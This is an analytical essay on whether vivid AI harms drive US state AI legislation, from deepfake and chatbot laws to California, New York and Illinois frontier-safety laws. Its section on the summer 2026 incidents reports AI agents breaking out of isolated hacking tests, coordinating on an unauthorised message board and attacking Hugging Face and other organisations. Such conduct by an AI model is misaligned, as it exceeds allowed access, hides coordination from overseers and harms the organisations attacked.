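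Even voters who care most about AI can vote on it only if the candidates differ. In the ABC poll, 26% trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 19% trusted Republicans more and 49% trusted neither. When half the electorate prefers neither party on an issue, that issue can have little effect on votes, however seriously people take it. AI's small effect on votes is therefore partly due to the parties, and not only to how voters judge the risk.

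### What catastrophe headlines do to concern about present harms

Hanna and Bender, among others, argue that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

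Each treatment group read five headlines with short lead texts. One group read only about existential threats, another only about immediate harms such as biased decisions and misinformation, and a third only about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

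Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to cause or be capable of causing each outcome, from 1 to 5. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this "capability" measure mixed up probability and severity, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened, both from 1 to 10. The third study used all three measures.

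Participants in every group of the third study rated immediate harms higher than existential risks on capability and likelihood, and about the same on impact. The similar impact scores are odd, since most people would call extinction worse than biased software. Part of the reason may be that a ten-point scale leaves little room above an outcome that already scores 7 or 8. Participants still took the low probability of a terrible outcome into account, so they did not show probability neglect, which means reacting to how bad an outcome is while ignoring how likely it is.

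The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines moved each rating compared with the control group.

| Rating | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1, from 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3, from 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3, from 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | 1, from 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3, from 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
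| | 3, from 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2, from 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3, from 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2, from 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3, from 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A P value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses and adjusted their P values upwards because, at the usual 5% threshold, three or four hypotheses would look significant by chance alone.

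Only one of the seven results on immediate harms suggests that catastrophe headlines distract from them. In the second study, the headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points, and the adjusted P value narrowly missed the significance threshold. The larger third study did not reproduce the drop. It estimated a change of +0.11, with an unadjusted P value of 0.45. The implied 95% range is roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop as large as the 0.42 points seen in May. If catastrophe headlines do make present harms seem less serious, the effect of reading five of them is small.

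The experiments are weaker evidence about public debate. Participants answered right after a single reading, whereas people absorb news over months. Because participants rated their worries separately, they could also report more worry about everything at once. Studies 1 and 2 included rankings, which force a choice, but the article's text reports no results for them.

The published analysis also tests only whether fear of catastrophe reduces concern about present harms. Salience bias would work the other way, with vivid present harms drawing attention away from catastrophe. The study design allows a test of this, because one group read only about immediate harms and then rated existential risks. The article charts every group's ratings in the third study, but it reports no coefficient for that comparison and draws no conclusion about it. Hoes and Gilardi's data and code are in a public archive,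 so another researcher could run the test without recruiting new participants.

### The finite pool of worry

The claim of distraction rests on an idea from psychology that people have a limited capacity for worry, so concern about one danger leaves less for others. The psychologist Elke Weber called this the "finite pool of worry" in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006). Her evidence included farmers in Argentina who, after receiving a drought forecast, worried more about the climate and less about politics, although the political situation had not changed.

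If the hypothesis holds for AI, stories about deepfake victims or children harmed by chatbots would make people worry less about catastrophic risk than they otherwise would. Legislators would then hear less about catastrophe from voters, regardless of what those voters would say if asked.

The Covid-19 pandemic provided a much larger test because it gave nearly everyone something new to fear. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same British people before and during the pandemic and found little sign that their concern about climate change had fallen. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, distinguished worry from attention. They found that attention to the pandemic displaced attention to climate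 change, but people who worried more about one tended to worry more about the other.

The AI experiments fit that second pattern. In Hoes and Gilardi's first study, headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. The effect was weaker in the third study, but six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are positive. A finite pool of worry would make them negative. Reading about one danger from AI may make people more suspicious of AI in general.

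Attention is limited, so an issue can drop off front pages, committee calendars and lists of the top two issues while people still worry about it. The 2026 polls largely fit this pattern, with widespread concern about AI but hardly anyone naming it among the country's main problems. However, surveys of worry cannot show whether stories about deepfakes and chatbots crowded out catastrophic risk, or whether the economy and immigration crowded out both.

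### Voters, experts and officials

Calling the voters' view a bias requires a benchmark, usually expert opinion. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compares how 400 registered US voters and 120 experts who had published at leading machine-learning conferences judged the likelihood and impact of the same 18 risk scenarios. The scenarios ranged from loss of privacy to the collapse of civilisation.

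Voters and experts both thought existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical harms, such as financial instability or loss of privacy, but much more damaging. Voters rated AI risks in general as more likely and more harmful than experts did, rated existential risks in particular as more likely, and were more eager to slow AI development. On this evidence, voters do not underrate catastrophic risk compared with the people who build AI systems.

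The comparison has weaknesses. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 experts and got 120 participants, a response rate of 1.5%, and those who replied may have been unusually interested in AI risk or drawn by the $50 gift card. The survey is also more than two years old. The experts may have been complacent, perhaps because they prefer not to think badly of their own work, or the voters may have been alarmist. Gruetzemacher and colleagues declined to decide which.

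Other expert estimates also suggest that the public is not complacent. Kestin and Soares report that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, though the average was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher numbers. In October 2026, a third of Americans called extinction a "high risk". The phrase has no fixed meaning, but if it means a probability above 5%, that third are more worried than the median researcher was.

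In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a newer and larger study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), 272 AI experts rated the severity of 24 risks for the years to 2030 on a five-point scale. They did this over three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which panellists give ratings and reasons, read one another's anonymous answers and may then revise their own. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts expected the worst harm from dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information.

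The panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. These figures are less alarming than they look, because an outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something intangible, such as democratic norms. One very expensive cyberattack could cross the financial threshold without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that panellists may have had different kinds of harm in mind. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis.

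This ranking partly resembles the public's. Americans put hacking at the top of the ABC list, and the experts put cyberattacks among their five worst risks. False information is also on the experts' list, and 51% of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to make online news and information less accurate. But the largest shares in the Annenberg survey expected damage to privacy (69%) and to children's safety online (61%), neither of which was in the experts' top five. The experts' top five also included competition between developers and concentration of power, which were not covered in the 2026 polls of the public.

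Part of that difference comes from the questions. Annenberg asked whether AI would have a positive or negative effect on each item on a list that didn't include catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues asked how severe the harm would be and how likely a catastrophe was. Many people can be sure that AI will erode their privacy without thinking that is the worst thing it might do.

Elected officials' views are less clear. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later, about six months before and after the release of ChatGPT. Majorities expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, weaken data security and threaten American democracy over the coming decades. They were much less certain about its effect on international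 conflict. Many did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI.

Support for regulation rose between the two surveys, and a majority of Republican officials came to support it. A product that millions of people could try may have persuaded officials when years of expert warnings had not, although Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out other causes. The harms that officials expected tended to be ones people could already see in 2023. But these are local politicians, few of whom will vote on a state frontier bill, and they answered before any frontier safety law existed.

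### Evidence that would settle the question

The evidence does not justify calling voters' beliefs about AI risk biased. When researchers asked voters and experts the same questions, both groups ranked the dangers similarly, and voters considered extinction more likely than experts did. What people fear does differ from what they vote on, but this could reflect bias, doubt that governments can help, or a lack of candidates with different positions. Expert opinion is also an uncertain standard, because the Delphi panel's estimates are averages of personal beliefs that nobody can yet check against outcomes.

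A better test would ask a representative sample of voters to rate the Delphi study's 24 risks, using the same severity scale and five-year horizon, and then to say which risks a legislature should tackle first. If voters rated dangerous capabilities as severely as the experts did but still ranked them near the bottom of the agenda, they would be discounting these risks when setting priorities for lawmakers. Much lower severity ratings would instead suggest that voters see less danger in these capabilities than the experts do.

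Measuring how AI laws affect votes would take an experiment like the one in which Gilens and colleagues described a hypothetical governor's spending on disasters. Researchers could describe a state legislator who had passed a deepfake law, a frontier safety law or no AI law, show each respondent one version at random, and compare how many would vote for the legislator in each. They could also vary whether an opponent wanted to repeal the law. If the frontier law won as many votes as the deepfake law when respondents knew what the legislator had passed, its weakness in real elections would come from poor publicity rather than indifference to catastrophe.

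The easiest way to test whether visible harms crowd out concern about catastrophe is to use the data already in Hoes and Gilardi's archive. Comparing existential-risk ratings between the control group and the group shown headlines about immediate harms would show whether seeing such headlines once lowers concern about existential risk. The rankings would show whether the effect appears when people have to choose between risks. Measuring longer-term effects would require a survey that questioned the same people every month and recorded which AI stories they had seen. It would have to start before the next widely reported deepfake case or AI accident to get a reliable measure of people's earlier worries.

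## Whether salience predicts which AI bills pass

Polls don't settle whether vivid harms move legislatures. The fate of particular bills is better evidence, but only where the three main explanations predict different outcomes. If salience decides, a bill should pass when its danger is in the news, whoever opposes it. If legislators avoid fights with powerful opponents, a bill should pass when nobody powerful objects, even if the public is paying no attention. If legislators put present harms first, documented harm should be enough for a bill to pass. Sexual deepfake bills met all three conditions, so their success fits all three explanations equally well. Bills on election deepfakes, algorithmic discrimination and frontier safety are better tests, because each lacked at least one of the conditions.

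### Nine cases scored

In the table, salience means how prominent the danger was in the news before the decisive vote or signature. Opposition means organised groups that lobbied against the bill or sued to stop the law.

| Case | Public salience | Organised opposition | Constitutional obstacles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes, 2025 | High | Low | Low | Most of the 68 deepfake laws passed by mid-2025 |
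| Election deepfakes, 2024 | High | Low in legislatures, strong in court | High | Many laws; a judge struck down two in California |
| Companion chatbots, 2026 | High | Moderate | Largely untested | 14 laws by July 1 |
| Algorithmic discrimination, Colorado | Low | High | Raised in a lawsuit, never decided | Enacted 2024, delayed 2025, replaced 2026 |
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Moderate | High | Low | Vetoed |
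| SB 53, California, 2025 | Low | Moderate | Low | Enacted without mandatory audits |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Low | High | Low | Enacted, then lost its ban on risky releases |
| SB 315, Illinois, July 2026 | Moderate | Moderate | Low so far | Enacted with mandatory audits |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California, September 2026 | High | Moderate | Low so far | Enacted; audits optional |

These scores are rough judgements, and anyone who assigns them already knows how each case ended, so a scorer may rate the opposition as strong because the bill failed.

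Subject to that caution, all four cases with high salience produced laws, but so did four of the five others, at least for a time. In the three cases with strong opponents, one bill was vetoed, one law was replaced, and one law passed without its main prohibition. Salience seems to be a fair guide to whether some law passes, but opposition seems to be a better guide to how much the law requires.

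### Election deepfakes in the statehouse and in court

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The calls gave legislators a vivid example in an election year, and many states passed laws on political deepfakes before November. Few groups will lobby to keep voter deception legal, so the bills met little resistance.

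California passed some of the strictest laws on election deepfakes, AB 2839 and AB 2655, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024. AB 2839 prohibited people from knowingly and maliciously distributing deceptive AI content about candidates in the 120 days before an election. AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label such content. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued immediately, and the social network X later joined the challenge to AB 2655.

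Federal judge John Mendez suspended most of AB 2839 within weeks. He accepted that California had a valid interest in protecting its elections but found the law far too broad because it also covered satire and political commentary. In August 2025 he struck down both laws. He ruled that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment, which protects political speech more strongly than almost any other kind, and that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from liability for what their users post.

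Salience and weak opposition predicted that these bills would pass, but not that courts would strike them down. The main opponents were satirists and a platform owner, who had little influence in Sacramento but needed only one successful lawsuit to overturn a law. Counting enacted laws therefore overstates how much of the 2024 legislation is still in force.

Activity fell afterwards, though by how much depends on the measure. Sexual deepfakes dominated the laws of 2025 in MultiState's accounts, but DU CAID still lists roughly 130 election bills for that year. Some states did act, including Nevada, whose law on AI in political advertising took effect in January 2026, according to a survey of state AI laws in the National Law Review.

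Fading attention after the 2024 election would explain a drop, but so would the court rulings and the fact that a state with a law on the subject does not need another. The 2026 midterms partly test the salience explanation, because an approaching election should have made the subject salient again. Brennen nevertheless describes state lawmaking in the first half of that year as focused mainly on chatbots, data centers and consumer protection. This is some evidence that salience is not the whole explanation, although legislators may also have noticed that the flood of deceptive videos they feared in 2024 did not decide that election.

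### Colorado's discrimination law

Colorado's 2024 act required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it but told legislators he feared it would hamper innovation. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the act by five months.

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the act. According to the National Law Review, xAI argued that the act violated the First Amendment, due process, equal protection, and the constitutional limits on states' power to burden interstate commerce. On April 27, a magistrate judge granted a joint request to pause enforcement. Legislators introduced a replacement, SB26-189, a few days later, and Polis signed it on May 14. The new law replaces the general duty of care with narrower obligations for companies that use automated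 systems in consequential decisions.

No court decided whether the 2024 act was constitutional. The suit may have given legislators a deadline and a reason to finish a retreat that business groups had wanted from the start, but the delay in 2025 shows that the act was in trouble before xAI sued.

Texas similarly narrowed its AI act before enactment. The first draft, in December 2024, resembled Colorado's. The version that passed in June 2025 forbids companies to develop or deploy AI "with the intent of unlawful discrimination". This ban depends on the company's intent, but rejected applicants usually complain that software trained on past decisions has reproduced the bias in those decisions without anyone intending it.

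Documented harm was not enough in Colorado, but the salience explanation could still be right because the harm was not vivid. Rejected applicants rarely learn that software sorted them, let alone that it did so unfairly. This kind of discrimination shows up in statistics, and few victims can testify to it at legislative hearings. Low salience and strong opposition predict the same failure, so Colorado is not enough evidence to separate the two explanations.

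Colorado's act also drew more opponents because it was broad. It covered every employer, lender and insurer that used AI in the decisions it listed, while frontier safety laws bind only a handful of developers. Strong opposition does not always defeat a bill, particularly when the bill's supporters are just as organised. California's narrower SB 947, which stops employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, survived opposition from the state's Chamber of Commerce. The state's labor federation sponsored the bill, according to Mondaq.

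### What the frontier bills kept and lost

SB 1047, by the California state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors every year, and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. During the summer of 2024, Wiener dropped a proposed regulator and criminal penalties for false statements, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Newsom still vetoed the bill. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected in his veto message that the bill set standards by a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk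 setting.

Wiener's SB 53 kept the safety plan, made it public and removed the ban on release. It also lost an audit requirement during the legislative process. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened the law and that provisions on safety and liability were traded away. The published plan must set out danger thresholds and what the developer will do when a model crosses them. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, by Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), a developer has 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, compared with 15 days for other critical incidents.

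New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a ban on releasing frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to weaken it. The final version, adopted in 2026, deletes the ban and lowers the maximum fines, according to *霍楚推進AI安全法 擬研究「緊急關閉機制」* in World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper. Edwards (2026) reports in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* that developers may now release such a model as long as their safety plans warn of the danger.

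New York's law still requires more than California's in some respects. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, large developers must register with a new state office, fund its work, report critical incidents within 72 hours and file an assessment of catastrophic risk every quarter. The public can also report suspected incidents. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

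Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, applies to developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Tam, in *United States*, it requires a yearly independent audit of their compliance, beginning in 2028. CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal* reports that Representative Daniel Didech, one of the bill's backers, said he would have preferred a strong federal law but that federal inaction had left states no choice.

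Of the two bills that would have barred companies from releasing dangerous models, one was vetoed and the other was amended to remove the ban. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws that passed as relying on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and defends this as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. On that reading, legislators dropped the bans because they were bad policy. But opposition from companies would have led to the same text, so the amendments alone cannot show whether that opposition or legislators' own doubts mattered more.

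### Companies that changed sides

Anthropic had reservations about SB 1047, but after winning amendments it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later it endorsed SB 53 outright. According to Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, by October 2026 Anthropic was telling Newsom that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks.

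OpenAI changed its position further. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026, when it also asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. Musk publicly supported SB 1047, but his company sued to stop Colorado's discrimination law. The trade associations hardly changed their positions. The Business Software Alliance opposed both 2026 bills, arguing that California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

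OpenAI gave up little by supporting SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate AI auditors but do not require any developer to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from January 2029, AB 1405 will bar unregistered auditors from carrying out audits needed for compliance with state law. The bill also forbids auditors to evaluate their own earlier work. SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of state-approved "independent verification organizations". In a lawsuit over harm from a company's model, an audit by one of these organizations is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The industry also lost something in the bargaining, since an early version of SB 813 would have offered certified developers a stronger defence against injury claims.

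The companies' shift makes it hard to attribute the outcomes of the California bills to public concern. Between 2024 and 2026, the danger became more prominent, the bills became milder, and some leading developers stopped opposing them. Each change would have made passage more likely.

### The incidents of summer 2026

On July 16, 2026, ten days after Pritzker signed SB 315, the AI hosting company Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems. OpenAI then found that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had probably broken in during a test of their hacking ability. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured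 tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026). By November, Newsom's office was referring to "dozens of recent incidents" in announcing new proposals (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

The attacks were loss-of-control incidents with identifiable victims, but nobody died. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no event in the incident reports disclosed so far had come near $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, the scale at which frontier laws define a catastrophe. The summer's attacks were therefore vivid warnings of catastrophic risk, but they may move legislators less than a disaster would.

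SB 315 could not have been a reaction to these incidents, because legislators had passed it by the end of June, according to the Transparency Coalition's count. Salience may still have played some part, since concern about AI had been growing for months. But the law shows that a state can mandate audits without a dramatic failure to point to.

California's two audit laws are weaker than Illinois's, since a developer need not hire an auditor at all, even though Newsom signed them on September 9, eight weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure. Both bills dated from early 2025, and the session closed on August 31, so legislators had about six weeks after the disclosure to rewrite them. News of the attacks may have helped the bills pass, but there is little sign that it changed what they require.

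### From September to December

Governors responded faster than legislatures. On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to carry out parts of the new audit laws about a year early and convened experts to recommend stronger ones. Three days later, Hochul appointed an official to run the RAISE Act and said the state would study emergency shutdowns of AI models. Edwards calls this a significant about-face, since Hochul had weakened the same act a year earlier. When reporters asked whether she regretted weakening it, she did not answer directly but said legislators could strengthen the law in the next session, according to World Journal. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* reports that she set up a state research center on AI safety in November.

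California's recommendations, released on November 18, went well beyond any state's existing law. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists them:

- independent auditors would have to test frontier models, and the state could license the auditors and perhaps assign them;
- developers would have to show that they can shut a model down, and would report critical incidents within 48 hours;
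- the state could limit the use of AI to design new AI systems, and developers would disclose how much computing power they spend on it.

State officials could also order a shutdown themselves if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. California has no such power now, and the recommendations are not binding until legislators act.

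Assigning auditors addresses a weakness in voluntary audits. A METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies that hire them.

Two of these ideas, outside audits and a working shutdown, were in the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. He had criticised that bill as not based on empirical evidence, and some evidence emerged over the summer. His reversal could therefore be a reasonable response to new information, a reaction to vivid news, or an easy way to take a popular position. He leaves office in January, and observers widely expect him to run for president. Hochul was campaigning for re-election when she changed her tone. Neither governor needed a vote in the legislature to make these announcements.

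Legislators mostly made promises. On October 27 a California Assembly committee questioned company executives about loss of control over AI agents, and its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, promised a "comprehensive" package when the legislature returned. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra pledged to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), while a non-profit that promotes AI auditing urged Newsom to call a special session instead of waiting. California legislators could not file new bills until December 7.

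BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* describes a "RAISE Act 2.0" introduced in New York by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright. Developers would assess risks every 90 days, report each quarter on how much of their research AI was doing, and be checked by state-licensed examiners. Regulators could restrict some computing when serious risks arose, and fines could reach $1 million a day for a first violation. At the start of November the bill was still in a Senate committee, while Governor Hochul had just signed a chatbot law for minors that legislators had sent her earlier.

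The contrast between the two New York bills is weaker evidence than it seems. The chatbot bill had already passed the legislature, while a bill in committee in November had little chance of a vote before January. Brennen found that most states had finished their sessions by July, so a wave of frontier laws between September and December was nearly impossible. Its absence is not evidence that legislators ignored the news.

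Bills filed for 2027 are more informative, but few states had filed any by early December. Missouri lawmakers pre-filed about 1,000 bills on December 1, and a veteran statehouse journalist told KCUR's *Missouri lawmakers may try to regulate AI, data centers and Flock cameras* (2026) that data centers and automatic license-plate readers were the trend. In November, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In Congress, a bill with protections against data centers' electricity costs cleared a Senate vote by 73 to 25, while frontier safety measures were still at the proposal stage.

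By early December 2026, the incidents had led to new plans, offices and hearings, but no state had enacted a frontier AI law written in response to them. Missouri's filings suggest that a danger in the national news does not automatically displace one that voters can see from the road, though one state's filings are weak evidence about the other 49.

### Salience fills the calendar and opposition edits the bills

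Bills on state governments' own use of AI, which are not in the table, help separate the two explanations. By mid-2025 they had passed almost as often as deepfake bills, at 20% against 23%. The harms they address have no vivid victims, and few companies have a reason to fight the bills, which suggests that weak opposition can be enough for a bill to pass without salience. There were only 64 of these bills, so their true pass rate could plausibly be between 10% and 30%, and deepfake bills may still be modestly more likely to pass.

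The clear difference between the two categories is the number of bills introduced, 301 on deepfakes and 64 on government use. Chatbot bills followed the same pattern over time, rising from about nine to nearly 126 in a year as parents' cases reached the news, while the share that passed fell. Most likely, salience mainly determines how many legislators take up a subject, and opposition determines how many of their bills pass and what is left in them.

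If that is right, the incidents of 2026 should lead to many more frontier bills in 2027, but a smaller share of them should pass. Those that pass would still tend to lack the strongest powers in the California recommendations, unless the largest developers keep dropping their objections.

Chatbot laws, which bind companies in both Republican-run and Democratic-run states, fit this account least well. SB 1047 also fits poorly, because it attracted far more national coverage than SB 53 and still failed. Press attention differs from vividness, though, and the coverage of SB 1047 was mostly about the fight over the bill and described no victims.

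### Why nine cases are too few

The table has no case in which high salience met equally strong opposition in the legislature, the combination that would best distinguish the explanations. Comparing the frontier bills with one another does not fill this gap. SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same author, state and governor, but differed in strength, in which companies objected and in how capable AI was at the time.

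Researchers would need several years of data to tell whether deepfake bills are more likely to pass than frontier and AI-safety bills. In 2025, about 23% of deepfake bills and 10% of frontier and AI-safety bills combined became law. If those are the true rates, a researcher would need roughly 125 bills of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Legislators introduced about 20 frontier and AI-safety bills in 2025, so at that pace the comparison would take about six years.

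California's next session may provide the missing case sooner. Mandatory audits and a state power to shut models down would impose real costs on large companies while the danger is prominent. If both pass in a form that developers still oppose, that would show salience can overcome opposition. If legislators pass the reporting rules but drop the shutdown power, the 2025 pattern will have held despite the publicity.

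A stronger design would compare legislators whose own agencies or major employers were breached with similar legislators elsewhere, and count how many frontier bills each group introduced in 2027. The comparison would be useful because agents attacked some governments, banks and companies but not others, largely for reasons unrelated to state politics. Both groups would have read the same national news and faced the same industry lobbyists, so a difference between them would suggest that a nearby, vivid case had an effect.

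Researchers would also need to score opposition and salience before the votes, for instance by counting lobbying registrations and news stories about victims in the two months before each bill's first hearing. They should do the same for 2028. A burst of bills in 2027 that disappears once the attacks leave the news would suggest that the vividness of the attacks drove the bills, since the evidence that agents can escape their tests would be just as strong a year later.

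## Whether laws on visible harms use up or build the capacity to govern larger risks

On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed California's two laws on AI auditors. The next day he signed SB 1119, which regulates companion chatbots used by children. Legislators had worked on all three in the same session. The chatbot bill may have taken time and effort that a stronger law on frontier models needed. It may also have left the state with staff, rules and allies that will make such a law easier to pass.

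### How a chatbot or deepfake law could displace a frontier law

Reading about one danger from AI does not seem to make people worry less about another, but legislatures have limited time. A committee can hear only so many bills before its deadline, and staff must analyse each one even if it later fails. Engine, which represents start-ups, counts more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states in 2026, close to 100 of them on chatbots. A legislator who asks colleagues to vote for one bill also uses up favours that could have helped another.

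Passing laws on visible harms may also make legislators feel that they have dealt with AI. The best-documented sign of this is that Newsom cited the narrower AI bills he had just signed when he vetoed SB 1047. He might have vetoed it anyway, and any such effect was short-lived, since he signed SB 53 a year later.

Drafting some laws also gives legislators little knowledge they could use later. For SB 926, California's deepfake law, drafters had to define elements of a crime that have little to do with how companies train or test a frontier model.

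### How it could build capacity instead

Laws on visible harms can also build the capacity to govern larger risks. Staff who analyse a chatbot bill learn how companies build language models, and an attorney general who must enforce the law may hire investigators with technical skills. Drafters can reuse definitions that have survived hearings and lawsuits, and agencies can reuse their procedures for reviewing audits. Groups that campaigned together for one bill already know each other when a legislator introduces the next.

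The same bill can both displace work on larger risks and build the capacity to do that work. Suppose a committee's staff need 20 working days to analyse a frontier bill from scratch, but only 12 if they have already spent 15 days on a chatbot bill. If both bills arrive in one session, the chatbot bill takes 15 days and saves 8, which leaves the staff 7 days worse off. If another frontier bill arrives the next year, they save 8 more days, and the total saving of 16 days exceeds the 15 they spent. Because the full savings come later, and only if the staff stay, a study of a single session would be biased towards finding displacement.

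### The most active states

MultiState counted 271 major state actions on AI by the end of 2025, including laws, regulations and executive orders. California had taken 38, Texas 16, Illinois and New York 15 each, and Utah 14. The three states with frontier safety laws by mid-2026 (California, New York and Illinois) were all among the top four. The chance that three states picked at random would all be in the top four is about 1 in 4,900.

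This pattern fits the building view, as does the timing in Illinois, which took its 15 actions before it passed SB 315 in July 2026. New York's place is less secure because its total presumably includes the RAISE Act, its frontier law. Without that law, New York would have 14 actions, the same as Utah.

But the same conditions could lead a state to pass both many AI laws and a frontier law. California, New York and Illinois have large populations and Democratic governments. California is also home to most of the leading AI developers, which gives its legislators a reason to learn about frontier models and people nearby to learn from.

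Texas and Utah help to separate these factors. Texas has more people than New York or Illinois and has taken slightly more AI actions, but it has no frontier law. Utah has no frontier law either, though it has taken nearly as many AI actions as New York with about 3.5 million people to New York's 20 million, so a state does not need to be large to be active. Republicans run both Texas and Utah, so among the top five, party control separates the states with frontier laws from those without, and the number of AI actions does not. Democratic control is not sufficient, however, since Democrats run Washington and Oregon, which have passed chatbot laws but no frontier law.

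MultiState's tally is also a poor measure of governing capacity, because it gives every action equal weight. The number of technical staff in each attorney general's office would be a better measure.

### Sponsors and allies in California

The main California bills had different lead authors. Aisha Wahab wrote the deepfake crime law, Steve Padilla wrote the two chatbot laws, SB 243 and SB 1119, and Scott Wiener wrote the frontier bills. Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813, one of the auditor laws. This weakens the idea that working on a chatbot bill takes a sponsor away from a frontier bill, at least in a legislature with 120 members. It also means that none of these four senators learned about AI on a visible-harm bill and then led a frontier one.

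Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, comes closest to doing so. She wrote AB 56, one of the child-safety bills that the California Governor's Office (2025) announced in October 2025, and AB 1064, the stricter chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed. In 2026 she was one of the sponsors of SB 1119 (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026) and wrote AB 1405, the bill for a registry of AI auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). In October 2026 she led the hearing on loss of control over AI agents. Her career fits the view that laws on visible harms build the capacity to govern larger risks, but the chair of a committee that handles AI would have dealt with all these subjects anyway.

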